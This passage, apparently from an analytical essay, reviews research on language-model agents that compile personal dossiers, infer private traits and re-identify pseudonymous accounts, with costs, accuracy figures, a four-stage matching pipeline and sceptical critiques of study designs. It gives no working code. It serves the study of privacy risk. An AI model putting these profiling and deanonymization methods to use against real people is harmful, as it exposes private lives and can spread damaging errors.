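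To compare the agent with people, the researchers hired three professional investigators at an average of $72 an hour. The agent and the investigators had to answer 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers, covering their families, relationships, homes and other details of their lives. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. According to Antipov, each investigation took them about four hours and cost $284 on average, and they answered 55% of the questions correctly. The agent reached 55% for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78%, including 15 questions that none of the investigators had been able to answer.

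Seven volunteers is a small sample. The investigators were also at a disadvantage because they could not interview witnesses, visit places or consult some records that exist only offline, as a detective on a real case might. This disadvantage weakens any claim that the agent can replace a detective. It matters less to the argument about ordinary people, because nobody was going to send a detective to investigate them.

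In a separate part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs, and cost about $100 each. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full and answered questions about it rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something similar, and another 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. These are the opinions of people who agreed to take part, most of whom have probably never investigated anyone.

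The median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings. Antipov reported that about 80% found at least one fact they considered extremely hard to discover. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, instead describes the same 80% as people shocked by at least one finding. The agent worked out the dates of one volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner and found that they overlapped, exposing an affair he thought he had hidden well. It also found a relative in a psychiatric institution, and a father who had disappeared years earlier, which most of that volunteer's friends didn't know. Overall, 27% of the volunteers thought their dossier could do serious harm.

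The dossiers also contained mistakes. Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one, which sounds worse than the result of a closer check on 20 volunteers' dossiers, where about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% impossible to settle. Both figures can easily be true. If each statement has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, a dossier with 115 statements has a 97% chance of containing at least one error:

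1 − 0.97¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.97

A text of 12,800 words could easily contain that many statements. Some errors were funny, such as when the agent mistook the Facebook page of a family's cat for the profile of a volunteer's sister. In another dossier, it wrongly stated that someone had exaggerated their achievements, an error the volunteer said could end a career. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm, and readers are more likely to believe an error when thousands of words of accurate detail surround it.

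Paleka and colleagues did not release the agent's implementation because of the risk of misuse. Withholding it may delay people who lack the skill to build their own, but other researchers had already built something similar from commercial models.

### Search, aggregation and inference

That earlier agent comes from *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also sorts what such programs find into three kinds. Some facts, such as an email address, are stated outright on a page and need only a search. Others are implied by a single text, as Melbourne is by the hook turn, and need inference. The third kind needs aggregation, which means combining several sources. For example, a student might post without their name about having a first paper accepted at a conference, and mention in another post the city where they study. Someone could then identify them from the conference's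 published list of papers.

Much of what Paleka and colleagues found came from search and aggregation. Their agent sometimes discovered pages by trying large numbers of possible web addresses, which few people would have the patience to do by hand. The affair came to light through aggregation and then a very short inference from the overlapping dates. A clearer case of inference involved Git, a program that records each change to computer code and the local time it was made. The agent used these records to infer the time zones in which people had been working.

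For other findings, it is hard to tell whether the agent deduced the information or found it somewhere. One volunteer was sure that his home address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have deduced it. He may have been right, but he could not know what every commercial or leaked database contained.

The 78% score is good evidence that investigating someone has become cheap, but little evidence of how accurately an agent could guess quietharbor's vote from sixty books. An agent can often find a person's relatives, partners and addresses without guessing, because they usually appear in some record, but the person's politics or religion may not be recorded anywhere. Staab and colleagues tested inference more directly, but from comments and for less sensitive traits.

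Chen and colleagues tested their own agent on 30 consenting researchers who were first authors of papers at a computer science conference. They chose academics because so much about them is public, which makes this close to a worst case. The agent received only a name and an institution. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and 93% of them were correct. Human experts found 15 facts in 18 minutes, all of them correct. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent found 70 facts in five minutes, and 92% were correct. Chen and colleagues put the cost at under $3 per person.

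They also asked 60 people how invasive each kind of discovery would feel. Participants rated aggregation as significantly worse than inference from a single text, but they disagreed widely about whether looking into someone's public information invades their privacy, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". The Supreme Court faced a similar puzzle with Medico's rap sheet, because the compiled list seemed to threaten his privacy even though the separate entries were public.

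### The price of 100,000 profiles

The effect of these prices is clearest when someone wants to profile a whole town or customer list, so the table multiplies each cost per person by 100,000. The first row uses the volunteers' estimate of 30 hours and the investigators' average hourly rate.

| Method | Cost per person | Cost for 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Person writing a full dossier | $2,160 | $216 million |
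| Agent writing a full dossier | $100 | $10 million |
| Investigator answering 55% of set questions | $284 | $28.4 million |
| Agent answering 78% of set questions | $70 | $7 million |
| Agent answering 55% of set questions | $16 | $1.6 million |
| Agent built by Chen and colleagues | under $3 | under $300,000 |

The rows are not all for the same kind of dossier, and the last is for academics with large public records, but the difference is still enormous. Writing 100,000 dossiers by hand would take three million hours, or a year's work for 1,500 full-time investigators. A police state might employ that many people for this, but a marketing firm would not. Many governments and large companies could afford $10 million, and a small business could afford $300,000.

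A lower price can make mass profiling profitable even if the results are no better. Imagine a firm that sells background reports. For one person in fifty, there is something to discover that a client would buy for $2,000, and the firm discovers it 55% of the time. Its average income per person investigated is:

1/50 × 0.55 × $2,000 = $22

If each investigation costs $284, the firm loses $262 per person and will investigate only people it already has reason to suspect. At $16, with the same success rate, it makes $6 per person, or $600,000 on 100,000 people, so it can profitably investigate everyone. Spending $70 per person would raise the success rate to 78% and the average income to $31.20, but the firm would lose $38.80 per person. The cheaper, less thorough search is the profitable one in this example, so most people may be investigated less accurately than an agent with a generous budget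 could manage.

The firm would also need to build or buy an agent. If that cost $1 million, it would add $10 per person when spread across 100,000 people, but the full $1 million for someone investigating a single tenant or son-in-law. Large organisations therefore gain most from a purpose-built agent. A landlord can still use an ordinary chatbot, but it will find less. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o with web search and extra time to reason, instead of their own agent, it found about nine facts per person, and 92% were correct.

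How much obscurity is left depends on the task. Paleka and colleagues write that agents "erode" the protection that cost provides, which fits a $100 dossier that few people would order out of idle curiosity. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) go further in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, concluding from their experiments in re-identifying pseudonymous accounts that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for the people behind them. Cost is an even weaker barrier to inference from a public bookshelf, because the titles are already in one place and a model can read them in seconds, so almost the only expense is downloading the pages.

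People might try to make it expensive again to investigate them. 爱范儿 describes a small test in which the researchers planted false details about one volunteer online, including an invented girlfriend in the acknowledgements of a paper and a changed birth year and home town. The agent recognised that someone was planting false information deliberately. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking whether she existed added just 5% to the cost.

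However, cheap inference does not reduce the time people need to read the results. At 250 words a minute, one 12,800-word dossier takes 51 minutes to read, and 100,000 would take one person more than forty years of full-time work, even without checking any statements. Anyone who ordered that many would have to let another program read them and decide which people to refuse, charge more or report. If the volunteers' experience is typical, about 97,000 of those dossiers would contain at least one mistake.

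## The view that the danger is overstated

A sceptic can accept that profiling strangers has become very cheap and still doubt that it threatens many people. The guesses may be wrong far more often than published accuracy figures suggest, particularly for rare traits. The studies behind those figures may also have tested the models on easier tasks than they would face in real life, or counted as inferences facts that people had partly stated and stereotyped guesses that happened to be right.

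### Rare traits and false alarms

Suppose that 2% of the people on a website belong to a small religious minority, and that a model is right 90% of the time both for members and for everyone else. Out of 10,000 people, 200 are members, and the model flags 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800, which is 980 people. The share of flagged people who are members is:

180 / (180 + 980) ≈ 16%

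About five in six people the model flags are not members. A study can easily hide this problem. If researchers test the same model on 100 members and 100 other people, 90% of the people it flags will be members, because members make up half of the test group.

A profiler can avoid the problem by acting only on confident guesses. Suppose the model gives everyone a score, and each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. The table shows how the results for the 10,000 people change as the profiler raises the score needed for a flag.

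| Cut-off | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for 90% of each group | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| Strict | 119 | 98 | 55% |
| Very strict | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The very strict cut-off misses 140 of the 200 members, but the 60 it finds may be enough for someone looking for members of the minority to harass.

A stricter cut-off helps only if some people have left strong evidence. Members are about 300 times as likely as others to pass the very strict cut-off. If each book were 1.5 times as likely to appear on a member's shelf as on anyone else's, evidence that strong would take 14 independent books.

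A profiler also needs the model's confidence to reflect how likely its inferences are to be right. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model extract lasting facts about users from their chatbot conversations and rate its confidence in each. They discarded the facts with the lowest ratings, but human readers still found many of the rest unsupported. In a small trial on 250 extracted facts, readers accepted 58%. Acceptance rose above 90% after a second program, trained on readers' verdicts, picked out doubtful facts for the model to revise. A profiler could probably add a similar check. However, the readers judged only whether a conversation supported each fact, so even those they accepted may not have been true of the user.

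### Tests that may be easier than life

Accuracy can depend more on who is tested than on which method is used. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, found that methods with reported accuracies above 90% were right barely 65% of the time about ordinary Twitter users. They blamed how earlier researchers had collected their test users. People who state their politics in public are the easiest to collect, and they probably also give more clues in their other posts. The methods also failed on users whose politics fell outside the narrow range in the training data.

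Relying on annotators' labels can also make a model seem more accurate than it is. In Staab and colleagues' Reddit study, annotators found usable answers for only about a quarter of the traits they looked for, presumably the easier quarter. If a model were right 85% of the time on that quarter and 40% on the rest, its overall accuracy would be 51%.

Re-identification tests can also be too easy. One way to build such a test is to take accounts under real names, delete the names and links, and see whether a model can recover the names. People who post under their own names have little reason to hide their home town or employer, so their stripped accounts may contain many more clues than the account of someone who was careful from the start.

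Asking users for their own traits solves the labelling problem, but volunteers may be unusual. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) used 435,314 Facebook advertisements that a browser plugin had recorded for 891 Australian volunteers, who had also filled in a questionnaire. From the advertisements alone, a language model guessed the volunteers' preferred party correctly up to 42% of the time. The researchers' baseline, always guessing the Liberal–National Coalition, would have been right for 3% of the volunteers.

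The Coalition was a very weak comparison because the volunteers were so unlike the country. In the sample, 37% preferred Labor and 35% the Greens, so a program that always answered "Labor" would have been right 37% of the time. Using the advertisements therefore improved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The model did distinguish the smaller groups better, with a macro F1 of 0.26 compared with 0.11 for such a program.

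Some of these weaknesses make the models look worse than they are. When an annotator is wrong and the model is right, the model's answer counts as an error. Cohen and Ruths also tested programs trained on labelled users, and a language model that needs no such training may perform better on unfamiliar groups. A profiler can also concentrate on people who reveal a lot, as the researchers did.

### Answers that are nearly in the text

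Sceptics can also object that many "inferences" require very little inference. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that passed volunteers' phone data to language models. The models inferred that one participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and took the drug Concerta. The participant's calendar contained an entry celebrating two months on Concerta, so the only step left was to link the drug to the condition it treats.

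Public comments contain even plainer statements. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) note in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* that people sometimes give their location, age and income in a single post. On quietharbor's shelf, the two guides for parents of diabetic children come close to disclosing a private trait, unlike the books about wolves and black holes.

To separate what people disclose from what a model infers, researchers could ask readers to mark every word or title that states a trait or almost gives it away, such as a place name or a medicine, and then run the model on each profile with and without the marked items. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are liberals, and that the model classifies 700 people correctly from the complete profiles and 560 with the marked items removed. Random guessing would get about 500 right. Of the 200 correct answers above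 chance, 140 depended on the marked items and 60 came from everything else. The researchers should also delete the same number of unmarked items from a third copy of each profile, since shortening a profile in any way gives the model less to work with.

Yukhymenko and colleagues ran something like the first part of this test on comments by invented people, using a commercial anonymiser to remove personal details, including locations. GPT-4 identified location correctly 80% of the time before anonymisation and about half the time afterwards. However, an anonymiser that deletes "Melbourne" may well leave indirect clues to the city, such as a complaint about hook turns.

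It makes little difference to the person with ADHD whether a stranger inferred the condition or read about it in a calendar, but the distinction matters more to people deciding what to delete.

### Names, photos and stereotypes

A model can also score well by relying on stereotypes. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave three models that could browse the web nothing but the usernames of accounts on X (formerly Twitter) and asked them to guess each owner's age, gender, social class and politics.

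The researchers first created accounts for 48 invented people. GPT-4o wrote the posts, and assistants published 30 on each account over 15 days. To learn which parts of a profile the models used, the researchers left out the photo on some accounts and the biography on others. Half of the accounts also followed 25 accounts that matched their supposed politics. X suspended 21 of the 48, including all 16 without a biography, so the researchers could not test what biographies contribute.

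All three models guessed gender more accurately when an account had a photo. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, failed to work out social class for accounts that had no photo or followed nobody. But only 27 accounts were left, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The models guessed gender and politics about as accurately for the suspended accounts, where only a name and photo were still visible, as for the live ones. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the models relied mainly on names to guess gender, and perhaps on names or appearance to guess politics.

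This is plausible for gender, which both OpenAI models got right 93% of the time. For politics, the three models were right 48% to 52% of the time, which is no better than chance with two possible answers, so equal accuracy with and without posts shows only that the posts didn't help. That is odd, because the posts were full of clichés, such as conservatives praying and saluting the flag, and liberals worrying about the climate and eating avocado toast. The models may not have retrieved many of these posts. The third model, a version of Llama, labeled no accounts female and correctly identified no conservatives.

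The second part of the study used 1,384 real accounts whose owners had reported their own traits in a 2018 survey. GPT-4o was right about gender for 78% of them, social class for 88% and politics for 59%. The last two figures are less impressive because the categories were broad. The researchers had merged the lower-middle, middle and upper-middle classes into one, so calling everyone middle-class might have worked about as well. They had also grouped everyone between "strongly liberal" and "strongly conservative" as moderates.

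GPT-4o was significantly less accurate at inferring the politics of conservatives than those of liberals or moderates. Most of the other biases largely disappeared on the real accounts, which were older and more active. This suggests, in reply to the sceptic, that models rely on names and faces mainly when they have little other information. That is less reassuring for people who post very little, since a wrong stereotype can still harm them.

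### Descriptions that fit anyone

Some studies ask the people profiled to judge the results. This avoids annotators' mistakes but is subject to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions as true of themselves. Most people would agree, for example, that they value honesty but sometimes keep their opinions private. A model that wrote such sentences would be rated highly without inferring anything specific about the person. The volunteers who rated their AI-written dossiers 8.2 out of 10 were probably less susceptible, because the dossiers were full of names and dates that wouldn't fit most other people.

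Researchers can measure the effect by mixing descriptions of other people with those of the participant. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues did this in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), with 64 employees of the music streaming service Deezer. Three language models each wrote four short descriptions of every participant's taste, using 15 of the person's most-played tracks from periods ranging from a month to a year. The researchers mixed these 12 descriptions at random with five that described other users, and participants rated how well each one matched their own taste, from 1 to 7.

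The researchers subtracted each person's median rating for the decoys from their ratings for the real descriptions. Participants generally rated the real descriptions higher, so the models had captured something specific to each person. The way a description was written also mattered. Ratings differed significantly between the three models, but the length of the listening period made no significant difference. One participant rated one model's description 7 and the other two 4, although all three models had worked from the same tracks.

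The Deezer study shows that self-ratings can be informative when researchers include decoys. The models only had to describe musical taste from music, so the study doesn't show that playlists reveal private traits. Inferring a listener's religion from the same 15 tracks would be much harder.

Radway and colleagues asked about private traits, but they showed each of their 465 participants five inferences, all about that participant. The study's app drew on contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten photos. None of this is normally public, and it reveals far more than a reading list does.

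| Participants' verdict | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

The program had selected the inferences it rated most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Even so, fewer than half of them were fully accurate, which weakens the argument that a profiler can keep only the best guesses.

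Some of the successes were also vague. About 24% of the inferences concerned the user "or someone close to them". One stated that the participant or someone close to them had a condition related to rheumatoid arthritis, which must be true of many people. If the researchers had shown each participant a few inferences about strangers, they could have measured how often people accept such statements anyway.

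A third of the model errors that participants described were about income, often because a model had inferred a person's wealth from the wealth of their area. Another 19% involved the wrong date or time, and 12% attributed somebody else's details to the participant. For example, a model inferred from photos that a participant had a personal connection to a horse, but the person in the photos was the participant's daughter.

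These results probably understate what a company could do today, because Radway and colleagues used older open models and allowed about three minutes of computing per person. They also note that advertisers already tolerate poor data, citing research in which large data brokers correctly identified people's gender and age group only 24% of the time on average. That figure and the models' accuracy come from different tasks, so comparing them can't show which method is better. But advertisers who already buy such inaccurate data are unlikely to reject a model because it is often wrong.

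### What synthetic profiles can test

Researchers could settle more of these disputes by sharing data, but publishing real profiles with their owners' traits would expose those people. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how users try to estimate and prevent such inferences, notes the lack of real-world datasets.

Yukhymenko and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-4 to invent 300 people, each with eight traits such as age, birthplace and income. Language models then wrote to one another as these characters in 103 simulated Reddit threads, with instructions not to state their traits. The resulting public dataset, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments. When 40 people tried to tell individual comments from real ones, they were right only 51.9% of the time.

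The researchers tested 18 language models on SynthPAI. Accuracy was about 10% lower than on Staab and colleagues' real comments, but the models ranked in the same order, with GPT-4 again the most accurate at 76%. SynthPAI is therefore useful for comparing models or testing a defence, and anyone can repeat the experiment without putting people's privacy at risk.

A test on invented characters can't show how often a model would be right about real people. If the characters with high incomes all talk about skiing, that may be a stereotype from the model that wrote their comments, and another model with the same stereotype will score well. The labelling also removed misleading clues, because human readers' guesses matched the characters' assigned traits 83% of the time and the researchers kept only the matches. In real life, the other 17% would be people whom even a careful reader gets wrong.

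Real people also do things that reveal little about themselves. When Zhang and colleagues compared real chatbot conversations with synthetic ones, readers found problems with an additional 22% of the facts extracted from the real ones. Among the facts that readers were unsure about, the most common fault was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. In another case, a fictional cover letter mentioned five years of marketing experience, and a model attributed that experience to the user. A model that infers that quietharbor has a diabetic child may be making the same mistake.

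SynthPAI also leaves out politics, religion and health, and it consists of comments, so it can't show how much someone could learn from a bare list of books.

### A test that would settle the matter

To find out how far a stranger could trust a guess about quietharbor, researchers would need a random sample of everyone who keeps a public shelf. Such a sample would include people with little interest in politics and show how common each trait is. The researchers would ask the owners about their politics, religion and health instead of relying on annotators' guesses. They would give the model only the lists of books, without usernames, photos or reviews, so that it could infer traits only from the owners' tastes.

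The sample would have to be large. A trait held by 2% of people would turn up in only about 18 of 891 participants, but in about 200 of 10,000. Some owners would refuse to answer, and they might be the ones with most to hide, so the researchers would need to compare the shelves of those who refused with the shelves of those who answered. They would also need to compare the model with a program that always gives the most common answer, and with one that uses only each person's age, gender and state. Repeating the test without titles that almost disclose a trait, like the diabetes guides, would show how much the results depended on them.

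The most important result would be the share of the model's most confident guesses about rare traits that were correct. If most were, people with those traits would have good reason to worry about their public bookshelves. If the share stayed near 16% even at the strictest confidence cut-off, the sceptics would be right about bookshelves, though not necessarily about comments or calendars.

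## Whether language models outdo the older matching methods

Re-identification is a good test of whether language models can do more than older methods or only make the work easier, because a match between two accounts is either right or wrong, while a guess about someone's religion is hard to check. Given a table of film ratings, a language model does little that the 2008 attack on Netflix's file could not. But it can identify some people from what they write about films, where an adapted version of that attack identifies almost none.

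### The Netflix ratings again

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents against an older matching program on the original Netflix data. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random and took between two and eight ratings from each person's history. They added errors by moving about half of the star ratings by one star and shifting the dates by up to 21 days. A version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's program and two agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, each searched for every subscriber among the 1,000. The agents had only general instructions in plain English to compare films, stars and dates.

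| Ratings known | Older program | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With eight ratings, the language model agents and the older program perform about equally well. The agents could write and run code, so they may have built something like the older program themselves. Their advantage here is convenience, which matters because people can now carry out the attack without understanding how it works.

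With two ratings, GPT-5 was well ahead but Claude was not. Ko and colleagues read through the failures and found that Claude often didn't choose between several candidates, while GPT-5 used weak clues, such as slightly closer dates, to pick one. The percentages count correct matches and don't penalise wrong ones, so part of GPT-5's lead may come from guessing more readily.

### From a table to ordinary prose

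Netflix's file was unusually convenient for an attacker. Most people discuss films in sentences, which the 2008 program couldn't process. Lermen and colleagues rebuilt the attack to work on prose in four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate. Their experiments led them to conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous accounts.

In the extract stage, a language model reads an account's posts and condenses them into a profile, such as an outline of a career or a list of films with the user's opinions of them. The Netflix attack didn't need this stage because subscribers had already rated films with numbers.

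In the search stage, Lermen and colleagues use a model to turn each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then take the candidates whose numbers are closest to those of the profile they want to match. Narayanan and Shmatikov scored candidates film by film instead.

The older attack accepted or rejected the top-scoring row without re-examining the others. The new version adds a reason stage, in which a model compares the original profile with a shortlist of candidates and picks the most likely one, which is often not the one the search ranked first.

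Calibration means deciding when to give no answer. The Netflix program based this decision on the gap between its two best scores, whereas the new version relies mostly on a confidence rating that the model generates. The researchers set the cut-off to reach a chosen precision, such as 90%, and report the recall at that precision.

### Two halves of 9,781 film fans

For their closest comparison with the Netflix attack, Lermen and colleagues collected people who had posted in 2024 both in r/movies, Reddit's largest general film forum, and in at least one of five smaller film forums, such as r/horror and r/TrueFilm. They treated each person's r/movies posts as one account and their posts in the smaller forums as another, and tried to match the two. They kept only the 9,781 people who had mentioned at least one of the same films in both accounts. Each person's two accounts had an average of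 2.5 films in common, and 48% of people had only one.

A language model turned the posts into reviews, each with a title, a date and a star rating that it usually had to estimate from the tone. The full method then reached 8.5% recall at 90% precision, matching about 831 people correctly and 92 wrongly. At 99% precision, its recall was 2.8%, with about 274 people matched correctly and three wrongly. The adapted Netflix method had 0% recall at that precision.

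| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The program was about fifteen times as likely to match someone who had discussed ten or more of the same films in both places as someone who had discussed only one film in both. The shared films may not explain the whole difference, since people with ten or more in common have probably also written far more in both places.

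The model, GPT-5.2, may also have seen these posts during training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Reddit, where both halves appear under one username. They doubt that memorization fully explains the results, because recall at 99% precision rose from 1.4% to 2.8% when they let the model reason for longer.

### Why the Netflix method fails on film talk

Eight ratings were once enough to single out 99% of Netflix subscribers. Recall was 0% here in large part because so few films overlap. If 1% of the 9,781 people have discussed a certain film, knowing that the person sought has discussed it still leaves about 98 candidates. A second such film would cut that to about one if people chose films independently, but nearly half of these people had no second film in common.

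The program also can't tell in advance which film will appear in both sets of posts. In the eight-rating tests on Netflix's file, at least six of the known ratings always had a counterpart in the right row. But a Reddit user might discuss thirty films in r/movies and only one of them in r/horror, while a stranger's r/horror posts mention three of the thirty.

The ratings are also vague. "It dragged, but the ending got me" could mean two stars or four. The dates are even less useful for matching. Netflix recorded the day a subscriber rated a film, and some people rated films on IMDb at the same time. A Reddit comment shows only the date of a conversation, and the same person may praise a film in March and mention it again in September because somebody asked for recommendations. Even in Netflix's own data, two films were no longer enough to identify a subscriber when the searcher had no dates.

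### Is the baseline a fair one?

Only partly. Lermen and colleagues changed the scoring formula in a way that makes the dates do extra damage. The original adds the credit for similar stars to the credit for similar dates. The adapted version multiplies the two and takes the square root. Suppose that someone gives a film the same rating in both halves, 180 days apart:

Original: 1 + e^(−180/30) ≈ 1.00, out of a possible 2

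Adapted: √(1 × e^(−180/40)) ≈ 0.11, out of a possible 1

The original formula still gives half the possible credit for the shared film and the shared opinion of it, while the adapted one gives about a tenth. The adapted formula also divides the total by the combined weight of every film that either account mentions, so, unlike the original, it lowers the right candidate's score if that account discusses many other films. The formula that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on the Netflix ratings already gave partial credit for near misses, although Lermen and colleagues describe the original as all-or-nothing and present theirs as more forgiving.

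The two methods also worked from different evidence. The model's final check uses the full text of the profiles, although the paper states that both methods used the same titles, estimated ratings and dates. In an illustration with invented reviews, the model matches two accounts because both praise the same actor in a rooftop fight and mention the neon lighting, details that a program with only titles, stars and dates would not have.

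Letting a language model use such details is fair, because the ability to use them is what it adds. But the film experiment measures how much people reveal when they talk about films, so it can't show that a model gets more than the older method out of titles and ratings alone. The Netflix rerun is better evidence on that question, and the model's advantage there was small or absent except when only two ratings were known.

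The abstract's comparison with "near 0% for the best non-LLM method" is also broader than the experiments support. All the older methods in the paper are adaptations of the Netflix attack, but by 2026 there were others designed to work on what people write. In 2006, Frankowski and colleagues showed in *You are what you say* that the films people mentioned in a public forum could be used to find their private ratings. According to Narayanan and Shmatikov, that method used an average of 29 ratings per person, far more than the 2.5 shared films in the Reddit data, and worked poorly when people mentioned films they had not rated.

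Other researchers had ignored subject matter and compared writing style. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues tested this on up to 100,000 authors in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012). A blog post about the work, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), reports that the program correctly identified 10% of the authors at 80% precision. *Are 140 Characters Enough?* (2014) cites earlier work that linked product reviews by the same author.

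The strongest omitted competitor is probably a neural network that Khan, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Metric Learning Approach to Account Linking*, trained on 300 million Reddit comments. Given 16 posts by one person, it searched samples from 111,396 authors and placed the right one among its top eight 76.5% of the time. When it used only the text, without the forum names or the time of day, the figure was 51.2%. Placing someone in the top eight is much easier than naming them with 99% precision, so these results can't be compared with those of Lermen and colleagues. But they make it very unlikely that the best older method would have scored near zero. The agent in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) combines the two approaches by measuring features of writing style and having a language model weigh them.

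### Careers instead of films

Some users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, link to their LinkedIn profiles. Lermen and colleagues collected 987 of these profiles, removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
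| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The 0.1% is one person, while the 45.1% is about 445 people. The older method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, or about fifty, but its scores didn't distinguish those correct matches from its mistakes. It used a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and couldn't use any information outside that list.

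The rise in recall from 4.4% to 45.1% is the paper's best evidence that a language model adds ability. The profiles were the same in both cases, but for the higher figure a model compared the candidates and judged how sure to be, which previously required a person. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives a recall of 33.0% for the same precision and number of candidates, without explaining the difference. Either figure, 33.0% or 45.1%, is hundreds of times the older method's recall.

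More candidates make the task harder, but only gradually. At 90% precision, the full method's recall fell from 68.3% among 1,000 accounts to 55.2% among 89,000, while recall for the embedding search alone fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. The researchers' fitted line shows the full method losing about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates. Recall would then be 45% among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million, though the last figure assumes the trend holds for a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

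In another experiment, the researchers split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two, removed a year of comments in between, and tried to match each earlier half to its later half among 10,000 candidates. Language models achieved 67.3% recall at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99%. The Netflix method, which compared only the lists of forums people had posted in, reached 0.4% and 0.2%. This version of the method didn't use dates or penalize prolific posters, so those two handicaps can't fully explain its failures.

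In some tasks, the older method had nothing to match against. Lermen and colleagues gave a web-searching agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, with direct identifiers removed, and it named 67% of them at 90% precision for $1 to $4 each. On two small groups of Reddit users, it named 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. It also apparently named 9 of 33 scientists from redacted interviews that Anthropic had published, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 search histories from AOL's 2006 release, chosen for their repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent produced ten names that the researchers could corroborate.

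### Easy targets and guaranteed matches

Most of these tests used stand-ins for anonymous people because, as Lermen and colleagues explain, unmasking people who really are anonymous would be unethical, and nobody could check the answers. The stand-ins are probably easier to identify. The Hacker News users had never been hiding, and each split account came from one person using one username, who had no reason to write differently in r/horror than in r/movies. Someone who keeps a second account so that it won't be linked to the first might write differently in each.

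Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of false matches should be similar for real accounts. Even if it is, precision may be lower, because every search in the film and LinkedIn experiments had a right answer among the candidates, whereas a real searcher often won't know whether the person has a second account.

In the experiment on split comment histories, the researchers added 5,000 people who had no counterpart. They report that even if only one search in 10,000 had a right answer, a simpler version of their method would still find at least 9% of the people who could be found, at 90% precision. The test was too small to support this claim. In a million such searches, 100 would have a right answer and the program would find nine. To reach 90% precision, it could make only one false match in the other 999,900 searches, and the researchers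 had tried only 5,000 searches without a right answer. If the true rate were one false match in 10,000 searches, a test of that size would more likely than not show none, but a million searches would produce about 100 false matches alongside the nine correct ones.

### What film talk alone gives away

Most people in the film experiment revealed too little for the program to identify them. At 90% precision, it failed to match 91.5% of them, even though there were fewer than 10,000 candidates and the right one was always included. The LinkedIn search had nine times as many candidates but matched more than six times the share of people, presumably because jobs, schools and cities narrow the field much faster than opinions about films.

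People who talk about films a great deal are the exception. If quietharbor reviewed dozens of films under one username and many of the same films under another, the chance of a correct match might approach the 48.1% in the last row of the film table. That row covers only 241 people, and the researchers did not repeat the film experiment with more candidates, so the chance across a whole website could be much lower. A match would also not reveal quietharbor's name unless one of the accounts showed it.

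## How much bare lists of films, songs and books reveal

Quietharbor's shelf is only a list of titles, whereas most tests of language models have used prose, which can be very revealing. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed everything people had said outright about themselves from their chatbot conversations, then had a language model guess their gender, age and country from what remained. The model scored 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country on a version of F1 that weights each group by its size. Always guessing the most common answer scored 0.52 and 0.26.

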